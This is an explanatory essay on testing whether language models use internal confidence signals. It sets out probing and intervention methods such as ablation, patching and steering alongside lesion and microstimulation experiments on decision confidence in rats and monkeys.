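# Testing whether language models use their internal uncertainty signals: lessons from perturbing the brain

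## What it means for a model or a brain to use a confidence signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer questions incorrectly. Researchers can often estimate whether an answer will be correct, or how much confidence the model will state if asked, from the numbers the model computes while it processes the question. Internal activity that allows such estimates is a confidence signal. Neuroscientists have recorded comparable signals in animals making difficult choices.

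A model or a brain uses a confidence signal for some behaviour if changing the signal alters that behaviour in the way a change in confidence should. Finding such a signal doesn't show that the system uses it, so researchers have to interfere with the signal to test this. Neuroscientists silence or stimulate neurons, and language model researchers overwrite or add to the network's internal numbers.

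The usual tool for finding a signal is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from internal activity. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form for confidence. Take the vector of activity $h$ at one layer and fit

$$p(z=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted vector $w$ is one candidate for a confidence direction, a direction in the model's activation space along which high-confidence and low-confidence cases differ. But the experimenter supplies $w$ and $b$, and the rest of the network may contain nothing that resembles them. In the words of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), "Decodability is a property of a reader".

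Two experiments on Google's model Gemma 3 27B suggest that a probe can read verbal confidence, the confidence a model states when asked, from activity at a position where changing that activity has little effect on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes read activity at the colon just before the model answers a multiple-choice question. At the best layer, this activity accounted for 39% of the variance in verbal confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) shifted activity at the colon before the answer towards high or low confidence, and verbal confidence hardly changed. It did change when they shifted activity just after the answer. The comparison is loose because the second experiment used mainly trivia questions without options.

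### Decodable information and used information

This problem is older than the work on confidence. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks, of a kind older than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from a network trained on this set with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same design trained on an equally large set of mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a further comparison, accuracy was only 61% for the same design starting from random word vectors.

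In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context, uses the grammatical information it encodes. They found the directions from which a linear probe could read a grammatical property, deleted those directions just before the word-prediction step, and measured the change in accuracy. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy (always giving the more common answer scores 59%), but deleting that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut it to 12%, compared with 56% after deleting the same number of random directions. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not track how much deleting a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

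The phrase-boundary result covers one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the boundaries. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as its training does, deleting the information about phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by about a quarter of a point.

The large positive effects needed more correction. The deletion method could remove hundreds of directions, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two of three repeated tests. With a method that removes only one direction per class, deleting information about detailed parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while random deletion barely changed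 it. The model does use the property, but most of the original damage came from removing too many directions.

Researchers have since found the same gap for other variables. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report that the features closest to a truth probe's direction are not necessarily the ones that drive a model's behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about what can be inferred from the mere presence of information.

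Brains raise the same difficulty. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that experimenters can read a mouse's behavioural state, or what it is seeing, from neural populations all across its brain, and that some of these populations turn out to have no causal role in the behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, though the pond doesn't use that information. They take from the philosophy of mind a stricter test for whether activity represents something. The activity must carry the information, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of being wrong. A confidence signal can easily meet the third condition, by being high when the answer is false, but testing the second requires intervening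 on the signal.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model described in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), each vector has 2,048 entries, and it passes through 28 layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

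$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)},$$

where $t$ is the position and $\ell$ the layer. The term $a$ comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. They cannot look ahead, so activity at a given token reflects only the text up to that token. The term $m$ comes from the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that number.

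Researchers usually look for confidence at particular token positions. *Shared Doubt* (2026) focuses on the last token of the question, before the model has answered, and the last token of the answer.

After the final layer the model rescales the vector. In the classic form of this layer normalisation,

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

$\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $h$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many newer models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. A matrix $W_U$ then turns the result into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

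$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{(L)}), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying every logit by a constant greater than 1 makes the model more confident in its top token. With two candidate tokens, for example, logits of 2 and 0 give the top token a probability of 88%, and doubling them to 4 and 0 raises it to 98%. A component can have this effect without favouring any token, by changing the length of the vector that goes into the normalisation.

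Log-probability confidence is calculated from these probabilities, usually as the average of $\log p$ over the answer's tokens. An average of −0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% per token. The entropy of the distribution, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is a related measure that is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Verbal confidence is a separate quantity that the model produces as text, and it can differ from log-probability confidence.

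### Interventions on a model

Let $a(x)$ be the activity of some component when the model runs on input $x$. The component may be one neuron, the output of one attention head, or the whole residual stream at one layer and position. Let $f(x;\,a \leftarrow v)$ be the model's output when the experimenter replaces that activity with $v$ and lets the rest of the network run.

Ablation removes the component's signal. The three common versions differ in what they put in its place:

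$$a \leftarrow 0 \;\;(\text{zero}), \qquad a \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i a(x_i) \;\;(\text{mean}), \qquad a \leftarrow a(x') \;\;(\text{resample}),$$

where $x'$ is some other input. Zero looks like the natural choice and is often the worst. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out, zero has no special meaning for most components. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of work, warns that zero ablation takes a network outside its normal range by construction. The output may then change because the network has met a state it never meets in ordinary use. Mean ablation is milder. For confidence, the make-up of the average matters too: Kumaran and colleagues averaged over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, so that their replacement carried a middling level.

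Activation patching copies activity between two runs, one on a clean input that produces the behaviour and one on a corrupted input that does not. It works in both directions:

$$f(x_{\text{clean}};\,a \leftarrow a(x_{\text{corrupt}})) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_{\text{corrupt}};\,a \leftarrow a(x_{\text{clean}})).$$

The left-hand version, called noising, damages a clean run and is a form of resample ablation. The right-hand version, denoising, repairs a corrupted one. Researchers often report the repair as a fraction, where $M$ is any measure of the output:

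$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

The choice of the second input determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activity from a prompt about the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, while using activity from the Italian translation finds those that handle the language. An experiment on confidence therefore needs two inputs that differ in the model's confidence and in as little else as possible. This is hard to arrange because questions that are easy for a model tend to differ in content from those that are hard.

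Swapping activity between inputs partly solves this problem. The experimenter runs the model on question $i$ with activity from an unrelated donor question $j$, giving $f(x_i;\,a \leftarrow a(x_j))$, and compares donors of different confidence with donors of the same confidence. The same-confidence donors serve as a control, because activity from another question may disturb the model regardless of what information it contains. If a low-confidence donor lowers stated confidence more than a high-confidence donor does, the difference suggests an effect of something correlated with confidence.

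Steering adds a direction and leaves the existing activity in place:

$$a \leftarrow a(x) + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar a_{\text{high}} - \bar a_{\text{low}}.$$

Here $v$ is the average activity on high-confidence cases minus the average on low-confidence cases, a common way to obtain a confidence direction. The number $\alpha$ sets the dose, meaning the size and sign of the push. A dose is hard to interpret without comparing it with how much activity along $v$ normally varies.

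An intervention also sets off changes further on. Let $D(a)$ be the state of all later components when the target has activity $a$, and let $Y(a, D)$ be the output. Changing $a$ to $a'$ then has two effects:

$$\text{total} = Y(a', D(a')) - Y(a, D(a)), \qquad \text{direct} = Y(a', D(a)) - Y(a, D(a)).$$

To measure the total effect of an ablation, an experimenter lets later components respond, and to measure the direct effect, holds them at their original values. Suppose an ablation directly lowers a logit by 3 points and later components respond by adding 2. The total effect is a loss of 1 point, and an experimenter who measured only that would underrate the component. This offset is called self-repair. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the direct effect with the later components held at their new values. In a nonlinear network, the two definitions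 can give different numbers.

### Counterparts in the brain

Most of these operations have a rough equivalent in animal experiments.

| In a model | Nearest counterpart | Where the pairing breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component throughout a run | Muscimol, a drug that silences neurons around the injection site | The drug spreads through tissue and acts for hours; ablation sets chosen numbers exactly |
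| Ablating a component at one token position | Light-driven silencing of neurons that carry an introduced light-sensitive protein | The timing is precise, but light reaches only some of the cells, and they may fire in a burst when it stops |
| Scaling down one class of component | Engineered receptors, which quieten the cells that carry them when the animal receives a matching drug | The drug weakens firing for hours and seldom abolishes it |
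| Steering | Microstimulation, a weak current through an electrode | Current excites whatever lies near the tip, including passing fibres; steering adds one chosen direction |
| Patching and swaps | None in routine use | The experimenter would have to impose the activity of one trial on another |

He and colleagues describe swapping representations as often technically infeasible in brains, though some attempts exist. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compare activation patching to optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. Both methods test for a causal role, but switching neurons on or off does not reproduce their pattern of activity from another occasion, as activation patching does in a model.

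The comparison between brains and models in every row also breaks down in three ways that don't depend on the tool. First, an experimenter can run a model on the same input with and without the change, and the difference is the effect on that trial. Experimenters still need to check that reruns match. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a rerun without intervention reproduced the model's next mention of an answer 99.75% of the time. An animal never faces the same trial twice in the same state, so neuroscientists compare averages, and random variation or a drift in motivation can look like an effect. Second, the experimenter can measure every later component of a model after the change, whereas electrodes sample a small part of a brain. Third, an animal can relearn a task between sessions with part of its brain silenced, but a model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so any recovery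 must come from mechanisms it already had after training.

Geiger and colleagues give brain lesions and model ablations a common formal description. Their theory, causal abstraction, states when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a complicated system: intervening on the system and then summarising the result must agree with summarising first and then making the matching intervention on the simple model. An ablation experiment needs a simple model with only three variables. These are the input $x$, the output $Y$ and a switch $z$ that records whether the experimenter has removed the component:

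$$Y = \begin{cases} \text{the predicted impaired output for } x & \text{if } z = 1,\\ \text{the normal output for } x & \text{if } z = 0.\end{cases}$$

The summary is faithful if the ablation produces the predicted impairment and doesn't change other behaviour. But the summary has no variable for confidence that ranges from low to high, so an ablation, like a lesion, can indicate that a system uses a concept without showing how. Swaps and steering can show more, because researchers set the signal to different levels and check whether the output changes accordingly.

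### Necessary and sufficient

Papers often report that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, using both words in a narrow sense. A component is necessary if removing its signal from an intact run breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if restoring its signal alone in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the phrases "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore", and stress that neither property implies the other.

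Suppose two attention heads each carry a confidence signal to the position where the model states its confidence, and either signal is enough. Ablating one head doesn't change the behaviour, so neither head counts as necessary, even though the model uses both. Restoring either head in a corrupted run repairs the behaviour. Now suppose the model needs both heads together. Ablating either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it. An experimenter who only ablates single heads will therefore miss them in the first case, and one who only restores single heads will miss them in the second.

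A component can also be sufficient for a trivial reason. A late component has already received everything that earlier layers computed, so restoring it may bring back the behaviour regardless of what the component itself does. Kumaran and colleagues note that their near-complete recovery from patching late layers at the final position was to be expected, because the model computes its output from those activations.

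A finding that a model does or doesn't use a signal also applies only to the prompts and behaviour tested. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, swapping internal states strongly affected which candidate answer a model mentioned next while reasoning, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function but spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. For confidence, this would mean finding one component whose ablation disrupts stated confidence but not accuracy, and another whose ablation disrupts accuracy but not stated confidence. If ablating a component harms both, the model may simply need that component to answer at all.

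### Measuring confidence

Researchers compare confidence with correctness to judge whether an intervention changed confidence for better or worse. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_b$ of similar confidence and averages the gap:

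$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\,\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf the average confidence. Zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

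$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_i = c_j), \qquad y_i = 1,\; y_j = 0.$$

Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma's stated confidence. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, and it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one roughly seven times in ten.

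AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so an intervention that raises every value while keeping their order can ruin calibration and leave discrimination untouched. Conversely, a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero and no discrimination. The Brier score is sensitive to both:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

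Lower is better. Because it mixes the two qualities, a change in the Brier score does not by itself reveal which of them moved.

### Three views of a perturbation

Researchers disagree about how much perturbation experiments can establish. Some hold that if changing a confidence signal changes behaviour in the predicted direction, the system uses that signal. Others argue that a positive effect may not show this, because a strong or unnatural intervention can change behaviour through routes that play no part in normal operation. A third group argues that a null effect may not show that the signal is unused, because a system may rely on a signal and still behave normally without it when other parts take over or carry the same information.

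## The view that perturbation reveals function: confidence experiments in animals

A brain, like a language model, may not use a signal that researchers can read from it. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation in the visual cortex, Cicmil and Krug (2015) give the example of neurons that respond consistently to mismatched images in the two eyes, although such images give no coherent impression of depth.

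A change in behaviour after researchers interfere with neurons is weak evidence by itself of what those neurons do, since most brain damage affects behaviour in some way. The animal experiments on confidence are more persuasive because researchers could predict which behaviour should change and which should stay the same. These predictions depend on where confidence comes from.

### First-order and second-order accounts

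On a first-order account, the brain reads confidence from the same signal that produces the decision. Suppose a monkey is judging whether dots are drifting left or right, and its brain adds up the evidence, counting rightward motion as positive and leftward motion as negative. The sign of the total gives the choice. The further the total is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be right, so the total also gives the confidence. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, found that neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex that represented the forming decision also encoded certainty about it. If the account is right, altering the evidence should shift choices and confidence together, and the size of one shift should predict the size of the other.

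On a second-order account, one circuit makes the decision, and a separate circuit uses its activity to estimate the chance that the decision is right. Silencing the second circuit should then disrupt confidence but leave choices as accurate as before. If the brain instead computed choice and confidence in the same circuits and used them there, it would be hard to damage one without damaging the other.

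### Rats that bet with their time

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, looked for such an evaluating region in rats. They trained ten rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go to a left or right port depending on which odour was stronger. The mixtures ranged from an easy 80:20 to an impossible 50:50. A correct choice earned a drop of water after an unpredictable delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. Nothing signalled an error, so the rat had to decide when to give up and start a new trial. On 10–15% of correct trials they withheld the water, so they could measure how long a rat would wait after correct choices as well as after errors. They used this waiting time as a graded measure of the rat's confidence in each choice.

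The best time to wait follows from three quantities. Let $C$ be the rat's confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that the choice was right. Let $\tau$ be the time constant of the delays, 1.5 seconds, and let $\kappa$ be the average rate of reward over the session, which the rat gives up by staying. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so a rat that was certain of being right would expect water at a constant rate of $1/\tau$ however long it had already waited. For a rat that is less than certain, every moment without water makes it more likely that the choice was wrong. Bayes' theorem gives the expected rate of reward after a wait of $t$:

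$$r(t) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{C e^{-t/\tau}}{1 - C + C e^{-t/\tau}}.$$

The denominator is the probability of having received nothing by time $t$, either because the choice was wrong ($1-C$) or because it was right and the water is still to come. The rat should leave when $r(t)$ falls to $\kappa$, and solving for that moment gives

$$WT_{\text{opt}} = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right).$$

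The first fraction is the odds of being right. The second is the same on every trial, and it is smaller when starting a new trial is more attractive. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the odds adds the same amount of waiting time, about one second here. If $\kappa\tau$ were 0.1, a rat with 60% confidence should wait 3.9 seconds and a rat with 90% confidence 6.6 seconds. If confidence is below $\kappa\tau$, the rat should leave at once.

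Nobody can measure $C$ directly, so Lak and colleagues derived it from a model of perception. In the model the rat has a noisy reading $m'$ of the percentage of one odour, chooses a side according to whether $m'$ is above or below 50, and has more confidence the further $m'$ lies from that boundary:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{|m'-50|}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right].$$

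The error function, erf, converts the distance into a probability under a bell curve whose spread is $\sigma$. The fitted spread was about 18 percentage points, so a reading on the boundary gives 50% confidence and one 18 points away gives 84%. The researchers estimated $\sigma$ from the rats' choices alone, which left only $\kappa$ to fit to the waiting times.

The waits matched the model closely. Accuracy rose from chance on trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on trials with the longest. The easier the mixture, the longer rats waited after correct choices and the less they waited after errors. The errors follow this pattern because a rat mistakes an easy mixture only when noise shifts its reading a long way, and the reading then usually lands just across the boundary, where confidence is low. A rat that had only learned to wait longer for easy odours would also wait longer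 after getting them wrong.

### Silencing orbitofrontal cortex

Earlier recordings had found neurons in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex whose firing tracked confidence. This region, at the front of the brain, helps to predict rewards. To test whether rats used this activity, Lak and colleagues injected muscimol into the region in four rats on alternate test days. On control days, the rats received saline or no injection. The researchers compared 11,106 trials with the drug to 24,032 without it.

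The drug did not measurably change accuracy in any of the four rats or across the group (p > 0.60). Average waiting time did not change across the group either (p > 0.80), although it did in one rat. But waiting times predicted less well whether the rat was right. They were shorter than usual after correct choices and longer than usual after errors, and in all four rats they depended less on the difficulty of the odour. A rescaled AUROC, which measured how well waiting times separated correct choices from errors, also fell in every rat.

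The link between waiting and accuracy matters more than the average wait because many things besides confidence can change the average. A thirstier rat might wait two seconds longer on every trial, but its waits would still distinguish right choices from wrong ones as well as before. A rat that could no longer use its confidence might wait just as long on average, but not longer after right choices than after wrong ones. Less precise timing does not explain the result well either, because it would make individual waits more variable but leave a difference between the average waits for easy and hard odours.

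Because this finding depends partly on accuracy staying the same, it matters whether the task could have revealed a loss of accuracy. Evidence on this comes from five other rats, which Lak and colleagues had excluded from the main analysis after finding that some of the injection tubes had missed their target. In two of these rats, the drug had also reached the piriform cortex, which lies just below and helps process smells, and their accuracy fell. In the other three, the tubes lay too far to the side, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting. The effect on waiting therefore depended on where the drug went. These results don't complete a double dissociation, because the two rats with lower accuracy had also received the drug in the orbitofrontal cortex.

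The result fits a second-order account, in that confidence reports depend on tissue that isn't needed for the choice, but it doesn't show that orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence. Lak and colleagues think it more likely that the regions making the decision compute choice and confidence together and then relay the confidence forward. Their model has this form, since one reading, $m'$, determines both.

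### Adding evidence with an electrode

Stimulation can add to a signal that silencing would remove. *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues, 2014) used stimulation to change the evidence for a decision. Two monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and judged which of two opposite directions they were moving. The coherence, the share of dots moving together, varied from 0 to 51.2%, and the display lasted about a quarter of a second on average. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had gone. Choosing it earned a guaranteed reward, 64–82% as large as the reward for a correct judgement. A wrong judgement led to a timeout of five or six seconds.

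The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. At the same coherence, they were also more accurate when they turned down the sure reward than when it was not offered. This implies that they were assessing the evidence on each trial and had not just learned which displays were hard.

Fetsch and colleagues then passed a weak current of 5–10 microamps through an electrode in areas MT or MST on half of the trials, at 63 sites. Neurons in these areas respond to visual motion, and neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions. Earlier work had shown that such a current makes a monkey choose the neurons' preferred direction more often, as though the dots had moved more strongly that way, but its effect on confidence was an open question. If the monkeys drew their confidence from a source that the current did not reach, they should still opt out most often at 0% coherence,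 where the dots really are ambiguous. If the artificial activity seemed unreliable to them, they should opt out more on all stimulated trials. If choice and confidence depend on the same evidence, they should opt out most often at whatever coherence now splits their choices evenly.

The peak moved with the choices. With the current on, the monkeys opted out less when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction and more when they moved in the opposite one, while the overall rate of opting out did not rise. The size of the effect on choices varied across the 63 sites, and the effect on opting out varied with it (a correlation of 0.87). Two independent signals would not be expected to vary together this closely, which suggests that both behaviours depend on a single decision variable.

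A model made the argument quantitative. In it, evidence accumulates into a total $x$ at an average rate proportional to the coherence, until the dots vanish or $x$ reaches a bound. The monkey then follows two rules:

$$\text{direction} = \operatorname{sign}(x), \qquad \text{opt out if}\;\; \log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x,t)}{1-P(\text{correct}\mid x,t)} < \theta,$$

where $t$ is the time spent accumulating and $\theta$ is a fixed threshold. Fetsch and colleagues let the current add to the coherence and to the noise, and kept the rule linking $x$ to confidence unchanged. They estimated the two additions from the opt-out choices on stimulated trials and used them to predict the direction choices on those trials. The predictions fitted well, with a current worth about 11 percentage points of coherence on average. Letting the current change $\theta$ as well did not improve the model enough to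 justify the extra parameter.

The monkeys might have been unable or unwilling to opt out more often than they already did, which would have hidden a general loss of confidence. Fetsch and colleagues tested this at eight sites in one of the monkeys by raising the current to 75 microamps, enough to activate neurons with many different preferred directions. That monkey became worse at the task and took the sure reward on 49% of trials instead of 45%. In 42 other sessions, the researchers added real motion to the display on half the trials instead of stimulating the brain. Choices and opting out shifted together, much as they had under the weak current.

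Unlike real motion, the weak current slightly reduced opting out on the most ambiguous trials. It also made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to motion. In the model, added noise explains both effects. Noise scatters $x$ away from zero, and an $x$ far from zero counts as strong evidence even when noise put it there. The monkeys were therefore a little less accurate and, where the dots were most ambiguous, a little more confident. An experimenter who looked only at confidence could have mistaken the increase for a direct effect on a confidence mechanism.

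These results rule out an evaluator that assesses the dots independently. They are compatible with a separate circuit that reads $x$ after the evidence has accumulated, because its estimate would shift along with the choice. The rat and monkey experiments are therefore consistent with each other. Changing the evidence alters both choice and confidence, while silencing a downstream region disrupts only how the animal uses its confidence.

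Later work has strengthened the first-order part of this account. *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment* describes monkeys that reported choice and confidence with a single eye movement. Their behaviour fitted a model that processes evidence for both in parallel and ruled out a serial model. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (2025), researchers decoded confidence from parietal neurons in monkeys that had never learned to report it. They add that this doesn't imply the monkeys use the information, and experiments that silence parietal cortex have given mixed results.

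### Cingulate cortex and amygdala

Two brain regions can both affect how long an animal waits even when only one affects its use of confidence. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues, 2019) showed this in rats that judged whether a noisy striped pattern was horizontal or vertical. As in the odour task, the rats could wait for a delayed reward or start again. The researchers put engineered receptors into the anterior cingulate cortex of seven rats and the basolateral amygdala of eight. Each rat received the drug that activates the receptors in some sessions and an inactive injection in others.

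In control sessions, waits grew by about 1.9 seconds for each step up in the pattern's clarity. Silencing the amygdala cut the average wait by 4.6 seconds, but waits still grew by 1.6 seconds per step. Silencing cingulate cortex raised the average wait by 3.5 seconds and removed the overall dependence on clarity, though some dependence remained on correct trials. Neither treatment reliably changed accuracy or choice speed.

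Stolyarova and colleagues also computed metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well a rat's waiting times separate right choices from wrong ones, given how well the rat can tell the patterns apart. Silencing the cingulate lowered metacognitive efficiency, but silencing the amygdala did not measurably change it. The amygdala result therefore looks like impatience, which has little to do with confidence. If the researchers had measured only average waiting times, both regions would have seemed to control confidence, in opposite directions.

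Sixteen rats that received a virus without the receptor gene showed none of these effects, so the drug and the surgery were not responsible. The 40-second limit on a trial did not constrain the longer waits either. A conflict with the odour experiment is harder to dismiss. Clearer patterns led these rats to wait longer even after errors, whereas Lak and colleagues had found the reverse. Stolyarova and colleagues cite theoretical work in which confidence can rise on errors too, depending on how the experimenter varies the stimulus. The rats may also have based their waits on how clear the pattern looked, but not entirely, since they waited nearly five seconds longer after correct choices than after errors.

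In monkeys too, disrupting dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impairs confidence judgements but leaves accuracy intact, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024). In one experiment it covers, monkeys used their own reaction times as a cue to confidence only after the disruption.

### One signal, several behaviours

A signal that affects a single behaviour might only control that behaviour. Orbitofrontal neurons, for instance, could control waiting without representing confidence. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, propose a stricter criterion. A confidence signal should arise whatever the source of the information and inform more than one behaviour that depends on confidence.

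Masset and colleagues recorded from single orbitofrontal neurons in rats and found activity that tracked confidence whether the rat was judging smells or sounds. The activity predicted how long the rat would wait and how it would adjust its choices on later trials. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* describes this second behaviour. A reward influences the next choice more if the rewarded decision was hard, and in rats this influence carried over between sounds and smells in both directions. The recordings are correlational evidence, so they show only that the signal could serve both behaviours. Silencing the same neurons would show that the signal does serve them if both behaviours then lost their link to confidence.

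The cingulate and amygdala experiment comes close to this for other regions. After the rats had mastered the task, Stolyarova and colleagues reversed the rule, so that the pattern that had meant "go left" now meant "go right". For each rat, they used one of two patterns that it had judged equally accurately but waited different lengths of time for. Rats that got their high-confidence pattern learned the new rule faster. Silencing cingulate cortex removed this advantage, so the region is needed for both uses of confidence, waiting and learning. Silencing the amygdala also removed the advantage, although it had left the link between waiting and accuracy intact. Evidently a region can be needed for one use of confidence but not another. The groups were small, though, because the seven or eight rats per region had to be divided between high and low confidence.

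In *Behavioral expression of decision confidence engages disentangled confidence coding* (2025), rats performed two versions of a task that differed in how uncertain the timing of the reward was. A similar proportion of orbitofrontal neurons encoded confidence in both, but the population's overall activity aligned more closely with confidence when the rats used their confidence to decide how long to wait. This complicates the missing experiment, because silencing the region might have little effect in one version and a large effect in the other.

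### Confidence or expected reward

All these animals were working for rewards, and orbitofrontal cortex is known to help value them. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silencing the lateral orbital area, a part of orbitofrontal cortex, made mice choose erratically between juices, a task that involves no difficult perceptual judgement. Silencing might therefore have made the rats in the odour task care less about the water, or made them less able to predict it, without affecting their confidence.

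Lak and colleagues reply that a loss of motivation should shorten all waits, whereas waits after errors became longer. The rats also moved between ports as quickly as before, and their unchanged average wait suggests that they could still judge elapsed time. Every reward was the same size and the delays always came from the same distribution, so the expected reward varied from trial to trial only with the chance that the rat had chosen correctly. Whatever the drug disrupted must therefore have depended on confidence. It may still have been a prediction of reward computed from confidence, and Lak and colleagues accept this reading. They describe the region as important for values that an animal has to infer on the spot.

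They are more critical of tasks in which the animal can opt out, because it may take the safe option out of inattention or aversion to risk. They raise this objection to an experiment in which silencing the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, made monkeys opt out more often without affecting their perceptual judgements. The objection is weaker against the motion experiment. A monkey that had become more cautious would opt out more at every coherence, which would raise the curve without moving it sideways. The monkeys also couldn't skip the judgement and wait for the safe option, because they didn't know whether it would be offered until well after the dots had disappeared.

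To separate confidence from value, an experiment must vary both. Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, had mice report the side on which a faint or clear grating appeared, and gave twice as much water for correct answers on one side. In their model, the predicted value of a choice is $Q = pV$, where $p$ is the mouse's confidence in the choice and $V$ is the learned value of that side. After a reward $r$, the mouse updates $V$ in proportion to the surprise, $r - Q$. With $r = V = 1$ and 90% confidence, the surprise is 0.1. If silencing halved $Q$, the surprise would be 0.55, and the mouse should learn more from the same reward.

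Before the outcome, the activity of both medial prefrontal neurons and midbrain dopamine neurons correlated closely with $Q$. Silencing the prefrontal neurons at that point strengthened learning from the outcome, as the model implies. Learning did not depend on the dopamine neurons' activity before the outcome, only on their response after it. A decoder would have found the same variable in both populations, and only the intervention showed which population's pre-outcome signal the mice were using. However, $Q$ is confidence multiplied by value, so the silencing doesn't isolate the contribution of confidence.

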